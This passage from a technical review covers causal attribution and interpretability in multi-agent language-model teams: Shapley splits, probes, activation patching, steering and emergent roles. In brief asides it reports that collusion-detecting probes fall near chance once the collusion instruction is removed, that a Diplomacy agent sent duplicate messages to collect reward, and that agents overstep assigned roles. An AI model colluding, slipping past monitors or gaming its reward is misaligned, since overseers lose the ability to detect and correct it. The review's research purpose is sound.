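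The effects through each agent alone usually don't add up to the effect through both. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed runs of the sepsis simulation, the discrepancy reached 95%. Shapley values remove this discrepancy by dividing the combined effect into shares that add up to it. In the example, the AI's share of the 0.374 is about 0.22 and the clinician's is about 0.16.

The part of the effect attributed to the clinician's responses also shrank, as it should, when the simulated clinician trusted the AI more and overrode it less often, and it reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. But even when trust was fairly high, there were AI actions where an alternative would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8, and close to 40% of these had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, an investigator who looked only at the total effect might conclude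 that the AI had recommended a bad treatment, when the alternative would have helped mainly by prompting the clinician to step in.

A second experiment, closer to the agent teams in this report, used a language model to plan for two trained actors that collected and delivered objects in a small grid world. When the researchers made one actor pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner changed its instruction and sent the actor to the green delivery point. Yet all of the agent-specific effect was attributed to the actor and none to the planner.

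This follows from the definition, because every version of the run fixes what the actors do, and this planner, like the Planner in the first section, affects the outcome only through them. The method therefore suits agents that act directly on the outcome, such as the clinician and the AI. In a team where agents mostly talk to one another, the analysis would have to let the Executor respond to the Planner's new messages to show the Planner's influence.

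### What the data cannot settle

The sepsis figures describe what would have happened to a patient whose treatment failed, which data about treatments can't determine on their own. Suppose half of all patients survive with ventilation and half survive with vasopressors. If the same patients survive with either treatment, a patient who died on ventilation would have died on vasopressors too. If each treatment saves exactly the patients the other would not, vasopressors would have saved that patient. A trial that gave each patient one treatment would produce the same data in both cases.

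Triantafyllou and colleagues rule out the second possibility by assuming noise monotonicity. This means that the possible values of each variable in the structural causal model have an order, such as from dead to alive, and that raising the variable's noise term never moves it down this order, whatever values its causes take. The noise acts like a patient's general resilience, in that a more resilient patient does at least as well as a less resilient one under any given treatment. A model of this kind can fit any set of probabilities, so data can neither contradict the assumption nor confirm it.

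The order of the possible values doesn't matter when there are only two, but with more, somebody has to choose an order, and a wrong choice can cause large errors. The researchers tested this in a simulation of six agents moving through a network, where they knew the correct order of the moves "up", "down" and "straight". Some wrong orders greatly increased the error in the agent-specific effects, though exactly reversing the correct order did little harm. In the sepsis simulation they did not know the true model, so they repeated the analysis with five other random orders and got similar average results. This supports the general patterns but not necessarily the split for one patient.

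The messages that a language-model agent such as a Planner might write have no obvious order, unlike doses of a drug, which run from low to high. An experimenter who controls the model can avoid the assumption by reusing the random numbers of the original run, as Mahale did. The result then depends on how the software turns random numbers into words, so two programs that produce the same probabilities might give different counterfactuals.

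### Causal contribution and blame

Blame depends partly on what an agent could have foreseen, so even a correct division of an effect doesn't settle who is to blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician should perhaps have predicted how vasopressors would affect the patient and how the clinician's own later decisions would change, but not how the AI would respond, especially if its software was new. If we leave out the AI's part of the 0.82, the clinician bears 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10 rather than all of it. Someone has to judge separately what the clinician should have known, because the calculation gives only the size of each part.

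An agent's responsibility also depends on its duties, as it did under TraceElephant's rule. The Shapley value doesn't account for duties because it depends only on how often the team fails. The Reviewer's verdict would still get 32.4 points even if the Reviewer's only job had been to check the formatting, as long as it accepted and rejected answers at the same rates. But the developers would then be to blame for letting answers reach users without anyone checking whether they were right.

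## Linking a component's internal states to the system's outcome

The methods described so far can show that the Reviewer's approval let a wrong answer through, but not why the Reviewer approved it. Asking the Reviewer is an unreliable way to find out. In *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models played poker and stated their reasons before each move. The reasons matched the move and the state of the game less often after the first betting round.

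Another option is to examine what the Reviewer's network computes as it reads the answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can read and change activations only if they run the model themselves, so most of this work uses fairly small models with public weights.

### Tools for looking inside one model

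A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict something, such as whether the Reviewer is about to approve. If it works on new cases, the activations contain information useful for the prediction. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may detect something other than what its label suggests. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that a probe's score for picking out colluding agents fell from 1.00 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, once they removed the instruction to collude. A probe that recognises "the Reviewer" may likewise detect only the Reviewer's prompt, and so its specified role.

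Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's output. Researchers run the model on two inputs, such as a right answer and a wrong one. They then copy one activation from the first run into the second and let the later layers compute the rest. If the model's verdict on the second input changes, the activation affects it for that pair of inputs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as definitive causal claims, which is too strong if the effect depends on the rest of the network.

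A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates a model's activations into something easier to read. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It is trained to rebuild x from z while keeping few entries of z non-zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and many features respond to something people can name, such as mentions of royalty. Researchers can boost a feature to change what the model does. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) found that this changed agents' appetite for risk in lottery games more smoothly than rewording their prompts did.

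Researchers can also remove a direction. The activations h at one layer are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the average difference between two situations gives a direction d in that space. If d has length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · d)d

is the same point with nothing left along d. If behaviour changes, the model was relying on something along that direction. Adding a multiple of d is called steering.

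Information that is easy to find in an agent's activations may still be hard to use to control the agent. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of an agent's activations predicted how decisive its choice of action would be, with a correlation of 0.77. But steering at the same place produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction.

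### From one model to a team

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for applying interpretability tools directly to trained multi-agent systems, which requires no change to the agents' design. The main alternative is to build agents simple enough to understand, which they say often reduces performance and scales badly. They suggest comparing agents' internal representations to find agents with similar roles, tracing which parts of a message mattered to a decision, and steering agents to cooperate or divide up goals. Probes could also track when abilities appear during training. They report no experiments, and they warn that some of these tools produce convincing illusions and that there are no known correct explanations to check the results against.

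These tools explain individual models, and they are harder to apply to a team. When an edit changes one agent's action, the history diverges from the original run, which can affect every agent's later decisions. A researcher can either keep the history fixed and score the edit on the agent's next output, or rerun the whole interaction with the edit and score the result.

The two scores can rank edits differently, because an edit can change the next output a lot without changing the outcome. In the example with 1,000 tasks, suppose an edit to the Reviewer's activations raises its rejection rates for right and wrong answers by 10 points each. The Reviewer now rejects 480 answers instead of 380, but the team's accuracy stays at 76.8%. An edit that raises only the rate for wrong answers adds 40 rejections, yet it raises accuracy to 79.2%.

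In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues studied both levels, but separately. They had three copies of a model debate 2,400 questions. When a Qwen model changed its answer after reading the others' messages, its new answer was predictable before it had written any reasoning in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. They then blocked attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text) between the messages and the answer. This removed essentially all of the measured influence in two models but left about a fifth in Qwen, which also carries information forward in another way.

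Debate made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than solitary reconsideration did. The attention experiment measured only how one agent's preference between answers shifted, so it does not establish a link to these shared errors. Blocking the same route throughout a debate would show whether it produces them.

### Cheap talk in repeated games

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) used both kinds of score. Cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly affect payoffs and binds nobody. Two copies of a model played matches of ten rounds, each choosing A or B every round. In half the matches, they exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice. The matches used four games, Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Harmony, which range from conflicting to aligned interests. In Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get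 3 points if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the player who chose B gets 5 and the other gets 0.

The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The experiment also varied the framing, with six options such as business or friendship, and covered 96 combinations and 19,200 pairs of players in total. The main measure was how often a player changed its action from one round to the next. Messages cut this from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. They significantly reduced switching in 71 combinations and significantly increased it in five.

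Most of the average comes from Qwen and Granite, which behaved oddly without messages. Without them, Qwen players switched in every round in 91.5% of cases, and Granite players in 83.2%. Messages lowered switching by 83.2 points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite, but by only 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon.

To measure the effect on the next output, Lorè and colleagues went back to recorded games with messages, kept the history fixed and changed only the latest message. If the model chooses A with probability p in one round and q in the next, the chance that two independent choices differ is

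p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The partner's real message lowered this by 12.9 points for Qwen compared with no message. For Granite it made almost no difference (−0.75 points, with an interval from −1.54 to 0.00), although messages had greatly changed Granite's play over whole games. Much of the gap arises because the recorded histories came from games with messages, so they already showed fairly steady play, which remained in the history when one message was deleted.

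The history could reverse a message's effect. A selfish message made Gemma's expected switching 11.9 points higher than a cooperative one did after the partner had played A, but 24.3 points lower after the partner had played B.

Lorè and colleagues then looked inside Qwen and Falcon, which both have 28 layers, as they played Prisoner's Dilemma. At every second layer, they took the average difference between activations after a cooperative message and after a selfish one. They first added this direction to 150 prompts without messages and measured how far it pushed the next choice towards A, beyond the push from a random direction of equal size. Then they removed the direction at every choice of action in 60 new ten-round games per layer and compared these with unedited games that had the same random seeds. These are the results for the later layers:

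| Layer | Qwen, push on next choice | Qwen, change in switching | Falcon, push on next choice | Falcon, change in switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.099 | +1.6 points | 0.030 | −5.0 points |
| 20 | 0.098 | +9.9 | 0.035 | +58.1 |
| 22 | 0.209 | +64.0 | 0.028 | +52.0 |
| 24 | 0.162 | +36.5 | 0.025 | +13.3 |
| 26 | 0.130 | −3.4 | 0.023 | +30.6 |
| 28 | 0.121 | +7.6 | 0.022 | +1.9 |

The increases at layers 20, 22 and 24 are significant for both models after correction for the number of layers tested, as is Falcon's at layer 26. The size of the push on the next choice predicts these increases poorly. In Qwen, the push is the same at layers 18 and 20. It is larger at layer 26 than at layer 20, but removing the direction at layer 26 had no detectable effect on play.

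However, the two tests differ in more than whether they score one output or replay the game. The single-output test added the direction to prompts without messages, while the replay test removed it from games with messages. Removing it for a single choice, with the history fixed, would have isolated the effect of replaying.

The edit at layer 22 raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. Independent random choices differ at most half the time, so the edit did not simply make Qwen's choices random. Qwen was confidently alternating again, much as it did without messages, when it switched 85.2% of the time in this game. One would expect this if the direction carried the messages' effect, but many kinds of damage might also make Qwen fall back on alternating. Lorè and colleagues did not test this by removing random directions in the replayed games, so they claim only that play depends on this component,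 not that messages work through it alone.

### Steering agents towards their roles

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, edited activations throughout whole runs of two software-writing teams, ChatDev and MetaGPT. They wanted to stop agents from doing one another's jobs, as when a code reviewer rewrites the code. For each role, they averaged the difference between an agent's activations with and without its role instructions, which gave a steering vector v. They also trained a probe to estimate the probability p that the agent was overstepping its role. As the agent wrote each token, the software changed its activations to

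h′ = h + αpv

where α sets the overall strength. In ChatDev, run on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the share of tasks with any overstepping fell from 42.7% to 7.8%. Across the two teams, the quality score rose by 10.0% to 11.1%, and the agents used 27% to 39% fewer tokens.

This is good evidence that a change inside the agents improved the teams' work, but weaker evidence that overstepping had been the problem. In unedited ChatDev runs, tasks with overstepping scored 20.75% lower than the rest. Even if overstepping caused that entire gap, making it this much rarer would raise average quality by only about 8%. The steering may also help in some other way, perhaps by making small models generally better at following instructions. That might explain why stronger roles helped here, even though deleting role prompts did not harm larger models' performance on mathematics problems.

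### Features in Diplomacy games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray them. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large Qwen3 model to play it by reinforcement learning and looked for changes in its behaviour over 25 rounds of training. They had 6,400 game records from two training runs, one successful and one unsuccessful.

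Their sparse autoencoder belonged to a different model, Gemma. They fed the records of Qwen's games into Gemma and noted which of the autoencoder's 262,000 features became active on the text Qwen had written. The features therefore describe Qwen's text rather than Qwen's internal states. Because the method needs only the game records, it also works on agents whose weights are private.

Single features were often uninformative, so Yan and colleagues had a language model group related ones. The groups showed the agent increasingly adopting a Napoleonic persona with royal titles. The agent also began sending duplicate messages, which made sense because each message earned a small reward. More surprisingly, it began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. In the unsuccessful run, the agent never learned to use the tool that ends a phase of the game. A feature for this tool distinguished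 that run from the successful one starting in the sixth round of training, three rounds before their rewards diverged.

Three experts found 85% of the grouped features helpful. In a harder test, 32 volunteers used descriptions of 18 patterns to judge which of two short passages came from later in training. The effect on accuracy varied widely, which could not have been predicted from the experts' ratings. Knowing that the agent had begun dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 points, while knowing about its switches into foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because some passages contained no such switch.

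Yan and colleagues also wrote ten of the discovered behaviours into the prompt of an untrained agent playing France and had it play whole games. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games with the new prompt and ten without, but the test statistic they report (t = 2.91, p = 0.006) fits twenty of each. With ten of each, the same averages and spreads would give a t of about 2.1 and a p just above 0.05. Because they added all ten behaviours at once, the test doesn't show which ones helped.

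### When one part's effect depends on the others

Each of these experiments edits something and attributes the change in outcome to it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this can mislead even inside a single network. Take two inputs, a and a′, and a component M. One can run the model on a′ and give M the activation it had on a, or run the model on a and give M the activation it had on a′. Both are activation patching, and one might expect them to give M the same importance. They differ by

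INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

where Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on input a with M's activation taken from a′. This interaction is zero if the later layers simply add up M's contribution and everyone else's, and it tends to be small if the two inputs are very similar.

In one example, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The model has 144 attention heads, small units that each move information between tokens. Restoring one head's correct activation in an otherwise corrupted run raised the score by 2.575, while corrupting the same head in an otherwise correct run lowered it by only 0.294. The head ranks first when heads are measured by restoration but twelfth when they are measured by corruption, because its contribution shrinks when the rest of the network has the correct input.

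Groups of heads interact too. Corrupting the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as doing this task lowered the score by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are intact but push towards the wrong name when the 26 are corrupted.

The proof concerns neural networks, but the formula uses only four outcomes, so we can apply it to agents. In the run where the Reviewer approved the Executor's wrong answer, the previous section's failure rates were 100% with both steps kept, 52% with only the answer, 40% with only the verdict and 23.2% with neither. The interaction is therefore 100 − 52 − 40 + 23.2 = 31.2 points. This equals the difference between the wrong answer's effect when the verdict is kept (60 points) and when it is not (28.8 points). The Shapley value gives each step half of the interaction.

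Anyone who claims that some activation in the Reviewer makes the team accept errors has to state what the rest of the Reviewer's network and the other agents were doing. Patching in both directions is a quick check. A large difference between the two results means that the effect depends on other parts of the system, but it doesn't identify which ones. For example, GPT-2 has four backup heads that behave like the main heads and have negative interactions, which suggests that they duplicate the main heads' work. But three of the four had about the same effect whether or not Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted the main heads.

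Finding the responsible parts means patching them in pairs or larger groups, which quickly takes a lot of compute in a team. Three agents with only 144 heads each have 93,096 pairs of heads. Replaying 60 games for each pair, as many as Lorè and colleagues played for each layer, would add up to about 5.6 million games.

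## Roles that appear without being assigned

The Planner, the Executor and the Reviewer have different jobs because somebody wrote them different prompts. Agents with identical prompts can also come to behave differently. A stable difference is an emergent role if neither a person nor a search process introduced it.

It isn't obvious how different roles could emerge among copies of one model, because two copies that read the same text and always choose their most probable output will do the same thing. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this the symmetry trap in *Theory of Scene*. They had two copies of a model collect eight balls without communicating. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. With no randomness in their choices, the copies never finished the task, because after each collision both revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Labelling one "Leader" and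 the other "Follower" didn't help, because the labels didn't settle who should take which ball.

Randomness can separate the copies. If both choose among the eight balls at random, they pick different ones seven times in eight, which is the highest rate possible for two agents that draw independently from the same probabilities. But the next choice is random again, so the difference becomes a role only if it persists. This could happen through memory, if an agent reads its own earlier choices and continues the same way. Labels can help too, if the agents agree on what they mean. When Yuan and colleagues prompted agents to work out one division of the task and take the part that matched their label, the agents succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict one another.

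A lasting difference may also come from an agent's position. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran four-round debates between one strong agent and two weaker ones, all speaking in a fixed order. On questions where the two sides would have answered differently alone and the group ended up with one of those two answers, the group chose the strong agent's answer 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Someone who saw only one order might mistake part of this effect for a leader's role, but reversing the order shows how much of the influence comes from position.

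### A game that requires different guesses

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested for emergent roles with a game that psychologists had used with people. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are.

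If ten agents all make the same guess, the sum of their guesses is always a multiple of ten. Suppose the sum must be 87. If everyone guesses 8, the sum is 80, and if everyone guesses 9, it is 90. The group can alternate between these totals forever, although seven agents guessing 9 and three guessing 8 would hit the target. Human groups often solve the game by specialising, with some players reacting to the feedback more than others.

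Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- Plain: the prompt explains the game and recommends always guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible.
- Personas: each agent also gets a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- Personas plus thinking about the others: the prompt also asks agents to consider what the others might guess.

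The third prompt includes an instruction to consider what roles the other agents might be playing, such as guessing higher or lower, and to complement them. Nobody tells an agent which role to take, but the idea of complementary roles comes from the prompt, so any roles in this condition are only partly emergent.

### Information that only the group carries

An earlier section argued that understanding each agent may not be enough to understand a team. One precise version of this idea is that a group can carry information that none of its members carries alone. Partial information decomposition (PID) is a way of measuring it. It starts from mutual information, I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For two sources and one target, PID splits the total into four parts:

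I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) from only one of them, and synergy (Syn) only from both together.

Exclusive-or is the smallest example of synergy. Two fair coins are tossed, and Y is 1 if exactly one lands heads and 0 otherwise. Seeing one coin leaves the chance that Y is 1 at 50%, so each coin alone gives zero bits of information about Y. The two coins together determine Y, so they give one bit of information about it, all of which is synergy.

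This example also shows that synergy doesn't require roles. The coins are interchangeable, yet their synergy is as high as possible. Finding out whether particular agents have particular roles requires a separate test.

A full decomposition for ten agents is too large to calculate, so Riedl uses simpler tests. One, called the practical criterion, compares the whole group with its members:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

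V_t is the group's error in round t, the sum of the guesses minus the target. X_{k,t} is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target, and the sum in S covers all the agents. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, even when one adds up what each one predicts separately.

A negative S is inconclusive because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent. Riedl sorts each quantity into two categories, high and low, so the formula's first term is at most one bit. If ten agents moved together and each predicted the next error perfectly, S would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits, and real synergy could go undetected.

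Another test, called emergence capacity, measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting their next pair of guesses, and takes the median over all pairs of agents.

### Separating roles from noise

Estimates of information from short games tend to be too high, so Riedl compares them with estimates from shuffled data. One shuffle swaps the agents' guesses within each round, which keeps the group's sum the same but breaks any consistent pattern in an agent's guesses. If the estimate drops, the original depended on which agent made which guess.

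The other shuffle disrupts the timing. The paper's main text describes it as preserving each agent's own pattern over time while breaking the alignment between agents. The appendix instead describes shuffling short blocks of rounds for all the agents together. This keeps each round's guesses together but destroys the order of the rounds, so a group that merely swings between too high and too low might also score higher than the shuffled data. Riedl also compares the groups with simulated agents that follow the midpoint strategy without coordinating.

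The paper looks for roles directly by fitting three statistical models (mixed models) to each group's guesses. The first includes only the round-to-round changes that all agents share. The second adds an average level for each agent, and the third also lets each agent's guesses drift at their own rate. A group counts as differentiated if either addition significantly improves the fit.

This test can mistake persistent noise for a role. The models treat leftover errors as independent across rounds, but an agent bases each guess on its earlier ones. An agent that guesses low by chance in round 3 may stay low for several rounds and appear to have a stable identity.

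### Synergy, differences and success

By the practical criterion, only 3.5% of Riedl's groups showed significant synergy individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Combining all the groups still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, which can happen if many groups have small effects in the same direction. After correction for the shuffled data, the median was above zero in every condition. The evidence was strongest in the plain groups (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest in the groups whose members thought about one another (p = 0.02).

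The pairwise test was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups in the third condition. Any three agents' guesses, taken together, helped predict the group's next error only in the third condition (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best two of them, and Riedl concludes that the agents had aligned with one another, which is closer to redundancy than to synergy.

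The pairwise result also depends on the analysis. When Riedl used three categories instead of two and removed steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the third condition did not (p = 0.991). In the comparison with the simulated uncoordinated agents, only the third condition showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl considers that comparison stricter, but the conclusion is not yet secure because it reverses with the choice of baseline.

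Differences between agents were more common with personas, and more common still in the third condition. Which personas a group received made no detectable difference. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, and each cell below lists the plain, persona and third conditions in that order:

| Model | Groups that hit the target | Groups with significant differences between agents |
|---|---|---|
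| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% |

Most groups passed the test for differences even when their agents had identical prompts. Riedl attributes the differences in plain groups to random variation and drift, so passing the test can't by itself establish a role. Differences also didn't guarantee success. The small Llama model's plain groups were differentiated 86% of the time but hit the target 11% of the time. With Gemini and Qwen3, asking agents to think about one another made differences more common and success less common than personas alone did.

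The Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning in circles about what the others were doing, so they needed an extra instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. This instruction may have created some of the stable differences that the test then found.

With GPT-4.1, success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014 for the interaction). Riedl calculated both measures from the first ten rounds only, since failing groups play longer and have more time to develop structure. He also estimates that the third prompt raised success by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with a 95% interval that just reaches zero (p = 0.053). He randomised the prompts but not synergy, so this estimate assumes nothing else affected both synergy and success.

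### Players that never change their guess

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models with earlier human data and found that people play this game differently. When the feedback included the size of the error, some people kept one guess for an entire game. They made up 4% of players in groups of two or three and 19% in groups of ten or more. Keeping one guess is useful because it leaves fewer players for the others to coordinate with. None of the language-model agents did this, but the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might.

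Telling each agent to develop a consistent role different from the others' did not reliably help. Mixing models made behaviour more varied but no more successful. With this feedback, small groups of mixed models solved 14% of games, while small groups using a single model solved at least 41%, whichever model they used.

Maini and colleagues also trained a model to repeat its guesses more often. Groups often did best at intermediate stages of this training, when agents sometimes repeated their guesses and sometimes changed them. All the agents in such a group had the same tendency, so a group may benefit from having some members repeat their guesses in each round, even if they aren't always the same members.

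The tests for synergy would miss one of the most useful roles in the game, the player in the human strategy whose guess never changes. These tests measure information, and a constant guess carries zero bits about the group's next error because a constant can't predict anything that varies. The mixed models could detect this role, though.

### Groups made of different models

Differences between agents are easier to produce when the agents run on different models, but those differences may come from the models rather than the interaction. El Kandoussi (2026) studied this in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, using 208 discussions with 13,786 coded messages. Most groups contained seven working models and planned a fictional project, usually a food-delivery app. The prompt gave each agent a neutral name, such as Agent-A, and a list of the other agents, but assigned no roles.

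Two language models labelled every message for five behaviours: saying something short and empty, commenting on the discussion, giving a named agent a task, naming at least two technologies, and agreeing with a named agent. A label counted only if both models applied it. A person checked 609 messages and agreed fairly well with one of the models (0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

El Kandoussi used cosine similarity to compare how often each agent showed each behaviour. The measure is 1 when two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions. It averaged 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups made of copies of Llama 3.3 70B. No other model was tested in groups of copies, so copies of another model might have been more or less alike.

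The next step was to remove parts of the prompt from the mixed groups:

| Prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Full two-line prompt | 0.56 |
| No list of other agents | 0.56 |
| No name for the agent itself | 0.68 |
| Empty prompt | 0.89 |

Without any prompt, the seven models were about as alike as copies of one model, so using different models was not enough to produce the differences. The change from 0.56 to 0.68 was not statistically significant, but with only 15 discussions in that condition, the test could have missed a real effect.

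Part of the convergence may come from the coding scheme. Two of the five behaviours require an agent to address another by name, which is harder when the prompt supplies no names. If agents mostly stop doing this and only list technologies, their profiles will look alike because little else is left to count. Something similar happened when El Kandoussi replaced the neutral names with the models' real names. All the agents talked more about technology, assigned fewer tasks and agreed less often, and similarity rose to 0.77.

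The study also tested each agent alone. Only 4.2% of messages then showed any of the five behaviours, compared with 64.3% in groups, and El Kandoussi concludes that the profiles come from interaction rather than from the models' existing tendencies. This doesn't follow, because an agent on its own has no one to delegate to or agree with, so even a model with a strong tendency to delegate would show no delegation. A better test would put the same model into many different groups. If its profile stayed the same in all of them, that would show that the profile comes from the model.

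Agents also sometimes compensated for a missing member. Most groups included an eighth model that its host had retired, so it returned only error messages. In the 21 standard discussions, other agents responded to its absence 13 times. They only noted the absence in eight cases, took over the model's work in two and reassigned it in three. The study did not measure the quality of the plans, so it can't show whether any of the roles, or this compensation, helped.

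Other experiments differ in how often lasting roles appear. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), agents without assigned roles shared a forum. 149 runs contained at least eight instructions to named teammates, but one agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of those runs. Agents that chose their own roles in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) kept inventing new ones, and groups of eight used 5,006 different role names across the tasks. By contrast, *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a division of labour that quickly became almost fixed, even among agents with the same skills.

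Emergent leaders may not help. *Silo-Bench* (2026) counts an agent as a leader if it receives more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. On the hardest tasks, runs with a leader never succeeded, while 33.3% of runs without one did. Leaders may have hurt those runs, or agents may have sent more messages to one agent because the run was already going badly.

### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

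These studies use at least four definitions of a role or a leader, which makes their findings hard to compare. Riedl and Rosas (October 2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the same problem affects the whole field. Researchers use "synergy" to describe parts of a network interacting, a team beating its members, and a person with an AI system doing better than either alone. Riedl and Rosas propose that the field call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Anyone could then refute a claim of emergence by showing that redundant and unique information account for all the system's information about those outcomes.

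Riedl and Rosas argue that PID clarifies what simpler measures detect, since a high overall correlation between agents could reflect either copying or complementary work. They don't want PID to replace those measures. Distinguishing copying from complementary work helps explain components because duplicate agents can replace each other, while a synergistic contribution from two agents requires both.

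However, the requirement is hard to apply to agent teams, and the paper lists many of the difficulties. One is that a game provides too little data. The pairwise test has to estimate the probabilities of 16 combinations of current and next guesses if each guess has two categories, and 81 if it has three. A game of 15 rounds provides only 14 transitions between rounds. Corrections and shuffled comparisons reduce the resulting bias but can't supply the missing data.

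The amount of synergy also depends on how one defines redundancy, because PID has four unknown parts and only three equations. If two coins are tossed again, but Y is 1 only when both land heads, the coins together carry 0.81 bits about Y and each alone carries 0.31. A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two separate amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another definition counts as synergy only the information about Y that one could reveal without revealing anything about either coin, which gives 0.31 bits. Exclusive-or avoids this problem because neither coin alone carries any information about Y, but real agents will rarely meet that condition. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no definition is best for every purpose and recommend checking results with a second one.

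Looking only at pairs can also miss synergy altogether. If Y records whether three coins show an odd number of heads, any two coins give no information about Y, but all three determine it. The practical criterion can detect such cases in principle, but information shared among the agents can push its score below zero.

The last difficulty is that synergy describes a pattern in the data, not its cause. Riedl and Rosas say the guessing experiment identified causes because it assigned the prompts at random. Random assignment shows that the prompts changed the measurements, but not that more synergy makes a group more successful. They also write that prompting agents to think about one another moved the groups towards synergy, but the pairwise test in the original experiment found significant synergy least often in groups given that prompt.

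Shuffling can't show whether the group depends on an agent's role, because it rearranges the record of a finished game and no agent gets to respond. An experimenter could test this by intervening in the game. If one agent has guessed low for ten rounds, the experimenter could restore the game at that point, replace this agent with a copy that has another agent's history, and let everyone continue. If such swaps consistently lowered the success rate compared with unchanged reruns, the agent's low guessing would be a role the group depends on.

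## How designed roles differ from evolved ones

In Riedl's guessing game, nobody told an agent to guess low, and no search compared agents that guessed low with agents that guessed high. Anyone explaining such an emergent role can therefore use only the agents' behaviour, without the instructions available for a designed role or the search comparisons available for an evolved one.

A designed role has a stated purpose, which an interpreter can test the agent against. If the Reviewer is prompted to reject wrong answers, the interpreter knows to measure how often it rejects wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. The Reviewer may fail this test, since agents can drift from their designed roles.

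An evolved role comes from a search that tried many versions of the system, scored each one, and kept some of them. On the selected-effect account, this selection history gives the role its function, but it may not reveal what the function is. If a search had kept a Reviewer only because it formatted answers for the grader, as in the first section, the search's log would show that the score rose when the Reviewer's prompt appeared, but not that formatting was the reason. People may have no word for some evolved roles.

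### How a search builds a workflow

Most searches repeatedly propose a workflow, score it on sample tasks, keep it if it does well, and vary the kept workflows to produce new proposals. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) did this with workflows written as code. A language model called a meta agent refined the workflow step by step, guided by a database of useful earlier workflows (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*).

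A meta agent that can write any code has a vast space to search. *HyEvo* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that ADAS, which uses such a meta agent, averages 75.1% on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, while the same model with no workflow averages 77.5%.

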